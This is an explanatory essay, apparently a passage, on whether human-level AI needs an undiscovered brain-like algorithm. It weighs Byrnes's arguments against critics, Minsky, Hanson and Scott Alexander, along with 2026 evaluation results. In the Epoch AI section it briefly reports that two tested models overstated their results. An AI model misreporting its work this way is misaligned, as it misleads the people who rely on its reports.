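Byrnes guesses that an AI using this algorithm could match a person while running on a single gaming graphics card. He expects training to take less than about 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that many in about 23 days. One commenter estimated that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times Byrnes's limit, but even that would have cost only about $200,000 in 2025.

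Byrnes's best-known estimate is that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the first version of the algorithm that does something impressive to superintelligence, a system far better than people at almost everything. *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes's estimate excludes the work of discovering the algorithm, which he thought in 2025 was probably 5 to 25 years away.

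### The cortex and its theories

The best evidence for a uniform cortex comes from animals whose brains receive unusual inputs. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use these cells to see. Much of the difference between cortical areas therefore seems to come from the inputs they receive.

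However, the rewired cortex was less orderly than a normal visual cortex. Cortical areas also differ in structure. The fourth layer, for example, is thick in the primary visual cortex and almost absent in the primary motor cortex. We can't tell how much such differences matter until we know what the layers do.

Existing theories of how the cortex works differ greatly. According to predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard applied to the visual cortex in 1999, each area predicts the activity of the area below it, and the lower area sends back only the errors. According to Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains theory, each small column of cortex learns its own models of whole objects. When someone grasps a cup, the columns for different fingers each identify possible objects, and a process like voting selects one. No one has used either theory to build a program with the abilities of a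 cortex.

Byrnes treats this failure as evidence that an important algorithm remains undiscovered. A commenter on his post objected that we might fail to recognise a familiar algorithm in the brain, because brains can't calculate the slopes used in training the way computers do. Someone who had seen only mechanical adding machines might likewise fail to find the carrying procedure in a transistor circuit. The commenter deferred to the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that AI models already explain many things about the cortex that had been mysterious.

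Another commenter, who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thought that the cortex and language models do roughly the same thing, building a predictive model of the world. On this view, the main things language models lack are equivalents of the structures beneath the cortex. Byrnes had told a different critic that AI researchers already know about the brain's other methods, such as learning from reward, and use them where they help. That doesn't fully answer the point, because researchers can know that the brain learns from reward without knowing what it rewards.

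### What a small genome implies

The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it holds about 750 megabytes. One commenter estimated that only about one megabyte of this codes for the brain. That is still enough for some 20,000 lines of computer code, and a commenter on a later post by Byrnes thought 500 lines would be enough for a basic reinforcement learning program. The size of the genome therefore limits how complicated the brain's design can be, but leaves room for much more than a simple core.

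A short description can also be very hard to find. A few lines of code can print the digits of pi forever, but someone who saw only a million digits from the middle would struggle to work out where they came from. Another commenter compared the genome to a compressed file, which looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it. Byrnes agrees that nobody will find the algorithm by reading DNA, and considers the cortex's uniformity a stronger argument than the genome's small size.

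The comparison with chimpanzees is also awkward for Byrnes, because if they have nearly the same algorithm as humans, the algorithm can't by itself explain why they don't do algebra. The human brain is about three times as large, and people inherit far more knowledge from earlier generations, so scale and accumulated knowledge may explain much of human achievement. Byrnes thinks language models use these same two things to make up for a poor algorithm.

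### A learning rule and what it learns

People also need a long upbringing before they can master a trade. One commenter knew of several brilliant people with very little schooling, but none who had grown up without human company. Even a perfect simulation of the cortex might seem useless until someone had raised it. In response, Byrnes changed his post to say that a correct theory *could* be turned into a simulation with human abilities. But he doubted that the upbringing would be hard to provide, and suggested that internet access and some simulated blocks to stack would probably be enough.

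He also pointed to deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a sign language with its own grammar when schools brought them together in the 1970s and 1980s. No adult had taught it to them, which is good evidence that children do more than imitate. However, the language developed over several years, as younger children extended what older ones had begun.

If someone found a simple learning rule in the cortex, it would explain how people acquire their abilities but not how those abilities work. The rule for training artificial networks has the same limitation. Someone who knew the cortex's rule could build a machine that learned algebra, but would still have to examine the connections inside it to explain how it solved an equation.

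### Whether we already know the parts

After GPT-4's release, a LessWrong commenter argued that researchers had known how to build general AI for at least a decade. It needs a model that predicts what will happen, a planner that compares possible actions, and a critic that judges the results. AIXI has all three in an ideal form, with the sum of rewards as its critic. The commenter thought the brain has them too, in fairly separate regions, and that GPT-4 was mostly a predictive model, with a little of the critic and no planner.

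This diagnosis has held up fairly well. AI companies have since trained models on problems with checkable answers, such as programs and proofs, rewarding correct answers. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, credits this training with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding.

But a list of parts doesn't explain the mechanism. The Monte Carlo version of AIXI had all three parts in some form, and it still struggled with Pac-Man. AlphaZero also plans and judges positions, and it plays chess better than any person. The difference between them comes from how the parts work, which the list doesn't describe.

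Researchers who accept the list also disagree about which part needs replacing. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants a better predictive model. His design predicts an abstract description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. If a glass is falling, it might predict that the glass will break, but not where each splinter will land. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has raised over $1 billion for a company whose systems will learn from experience without imitating people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

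Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, reduces the list to a single item, prediction, which his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* treats as the basis of intelligence. The chapter *Other Minds*, published by Antikythera, describes *Portia*, a spider about a centimetre long that hunts other spiders. It plucks its victim's web and learns by trial and error which signals work on each species. It may also take a detour of up to an hour, out of sight of its prey, and must then keep track of what the other spider is likely to do.

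A digger wasp seems to plan too. It drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. Fabre could make it repeat this dozens of times.

Prediction describes well what *Portia* can do that the wasp at its burrow cannot. But language models and chess programs also predict, by quite different methods, so "prediction" describes a task and belongs at the top of Marr's three levels. To explain the spider's mechanism, we would need to know how such a small brain keeps track of prey it can no longer see.

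### Many methods and no core

Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent, and that no single principle explains what they achieve together. Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion in his debates with Yudkowsky, which began in 2008. He thought a mind's power comes mostly from a large stock of knowledge and specialised tools that takes a long time to accumulate, and that no single insight about its design would make much difference.

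Evolution gives some support to this view. As a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out, natural selection works by small changes, and each usually has to be useful when it appears. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of many separate improvements, perhaps 20. The commenter acknowledged that one of them might still provide most of the benefit.

Another reader replied that even if brains evolved gradually, people copying one might not make gradual progress. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines that also worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

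The strongest evidence against Minsky and Hanson is that a single training method produces many skills. The expert systems of the 1970s needed hundreds of hand-written rules just to diagnose infections. A language model learns some medicine, law and chemistry by predicting text, without a separate program for each. The variety of human skills is therefore poor evidence for an equal variety of learning methods.

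Minsky and Byrnes could both be partly right, since a simple learning method can produce a messy collection of skills. For example, some language models add numbers by combining many partial rules. The two views conflict only over whether learning itself has a simple core.

### Whether a simple core would mean fast progress

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that a simple core need not lead quickly to superintelligence. He thought a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, even though those models took many years to develop. He added that an early version of a brain-like algorithm might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, and that companies would probably combine it with language models and improve it step by step.

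Byrnes compared his expected algorithm to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimated that the second stage would take 30 to 300 times as much computation as the first. Byrnes answered that an incomplete brain-like algorithm would do nothing that language models couldn't do better, so by the time anyone noticed it, it would be almost finished. This may be true if the first impressive result requires every important part, but if a few parts are enough, the others could take years to find.

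The history of language models offers a partial test. By one estimate, better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested key innovations from this period in small experiments and could account for less than a factor of 10 of this gain. It estimates that other known innovations added less than another factor of 10.

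Most of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more as models get larger. A summary by the same group, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, concludes that apparent progress in algorithms may owe more to growth in computing power than to a long series of small ideas. Suppose a new design is 5 times as efficient as the old one in a small model and 50 times in a large one. Engineers who adopt it in a small model and then build a large one will seem to have improved their algorithm tenfold, although they have only made the model larger.

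Drawing on these findings, Byrnes estimated in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer, had improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He took this to suggest that researchers soon get close to the best an approach can do, so a new approach would also mature quickly. He called the evidence weak and noted that the history of image recognition might look different.

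One of Byrnes's own examples partly supports Hanson. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, whereas nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, cost $73 to train. Byrnes suggested that this 600-fold saving might come from a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient software and 8 for better training data. Better training data is the largest factor in this rough breakdown, but Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to depend much less on such data.

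### How soon a new paradigm could arrive

People who think that AI needs a new paradigm often infer that human-level AI must be far away. Scott Alexander disputed this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Nine years had passed since the invention of the Transformer, so by this rule the median wait for an equally important idea should be nine more.

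A common version of the rule puts the chance that the idea arrives within *x* years at *x* ÷ (*x* + 9), which gives 25% for three years and 50% for nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dated to 2010, the rule gives a 25% chance within about five years. These figures depend on which past advances one counts. Starting from the chatbots of 2022 would make the expected wait much shorter, and starting from the first neural networks would make it several decades. The rule also can't show whether there is a central mechanism to discover.

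Alexander and Byrnes agree that a new paradigm could arrive soon, but expect different results. Alexander thinks AI companies will look for one only when larger language models stop improving. The companies would then try the proposals they already had, and progress would continue from the same point at about the same rate. Byrnes expects a small group working on an obscure method to overtake everyone within two years of its first impressive result. Alexander's forecast depends on the new method needing a lot of computing power, since otherwise the large companies' data centres would give them little advantage.

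### The results of 2026

Byrnes also had to explain why nobody has found a much better algorithm if one exists. He pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He suggested that a proof might be short and elegant and still take a very long time to find.

In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This supports the analogy's point, since more than 160 years of failure had not meant that there was nothing to find. But it weakens another of Byrnes's expectations, that language models would remain research tools, like search engines, and would not become independent researchers. If AI can help settle a question that defeated mathematicians for so long, it may also help find the missing algorithm, if there is one.

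Progress in mathematics has been fast. In 2025, a commenter who worked a lot with mathematics reported that OpenAI's o3 made an error in at least 95% of the nontrivial proofs he asked it for. The successes since then favour the view that known methods are enough, at least where a computer can check the answer.

Byrnes defended his position in July 2026, before the proof, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. He argued that language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, and that reinforcement learning (RL) then adjusts them slightly. A model that writes 10,000 tokens and learns only whether its answer was right gets at most 1 bit of information, whereas predicting 10,000 tokens of text at 1 bit each gives it 10,000 bits. Byrnes suggested that even if reinforcement learning took half the computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

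A reader objected that some bits matter far more than others. The name of a bakery's best-known pastry and a better way of reasoning might take up equal space, but only the reasoning helps with other problems. Small adjustments can also have large effects. If a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 10% of the time, it will practically never finish. If training raises that figure to 95%, it will finish about 36% of the time. Byrnes, who used similar numbers, didn't count this as discovering a new kind of solution, but the improvement still matters to anyone who needs the proof.

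He also compared the mathematical results he had seen by then with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of 72 hours. Mathematicians could understand the new results quickly using ideas they already had. He saw nothing like the 200 years of new concepts that had built modern number theory. This suggests testing later proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, by how much new theory mathematicians have to learn before they can follow them.

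METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

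This steady growth fits the view that the main parts are known and need only improvement. It also fits Hanson's view that intelligence comes from accumulating tools, and counts against the claim that language models had already reached their limit. But 27 hours is far less than the time needed for Byrnes's example, building a company. If that takes one person five years, or about 10,000 hours, the trend would reach it after eight or nine more doublings, in roughly two and a half years. This extrapolation assumes that progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work whose success may not be clear for years. METR did find that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

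Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) is the best recent evidence for Byrnes's view. The research group asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models already knew of the method and did better, but didn't fully solve the task. We would expect these results if language models depend heavily on what people have already worked out.

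Other explanations are possible. Both models overstated their results, which suggests a weak critic, and the commenter who listed three parts could say that the critic needs more work. Hanson could say that the models lacked the many small skills researchers pick up over years of experiments. The result also comes from only one task, and most human researchers didn't invent the method either.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

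None of these results identifies a mechanism, because several mechanisms could produce the same success. A model would get the same METR score for finishing a 27-hour programming task whether it used a general problem-solving method, combined thousands of specialised ones, or adapted solutions it had seen.

The start-up Unreasonable Labs had this difficulty with its product, which combines a language model with explicit reasoning about concepts. The company reported that when an engineer asked for a strong, flexible and light sheet, the system proposed layers of scales like those on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got a similar answer. Scientists had been publishing work on such structures for decades, so either system might have drawn on their papers.

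An easier claim to test is Byrnes's prediction that a language model trained without any grammatical language would never invent one, although the children in Nicaragua did. A commenter replied that in a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, artificial agents that started with no language developed simple combinations of symbols to direct one another. Byrnes answered that these agents learned without imitation, so they were nothing like language models. On that reasoning, the experiment doesn't refute his claim about language models, but it does show that reinforcement learning, a known method, can produce at least the beginnings of a language.

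Byrnes's wider claim is that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will, but he finds it tricky to turn this into predictions about what the models will fail to do. A reader commenting on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* objected that Byrnes defines learning too narrowly. The reader argued that if a model filled a database with the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody had written yet, and could use them, most people would say it had learned something. The reader also cited work from February 2026 by the company Sakana on updating a language model instantly from a document.

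Researchers could make the disagreement more precise by having a model work for months in a field with unfamiliar rules and no human literature. Byrnes would expect it to stop improving early. If it kept building new concepts on earlier ones, that would be strong evidence against his claim, though researchers would still have to look inside the model to learn how it did so.
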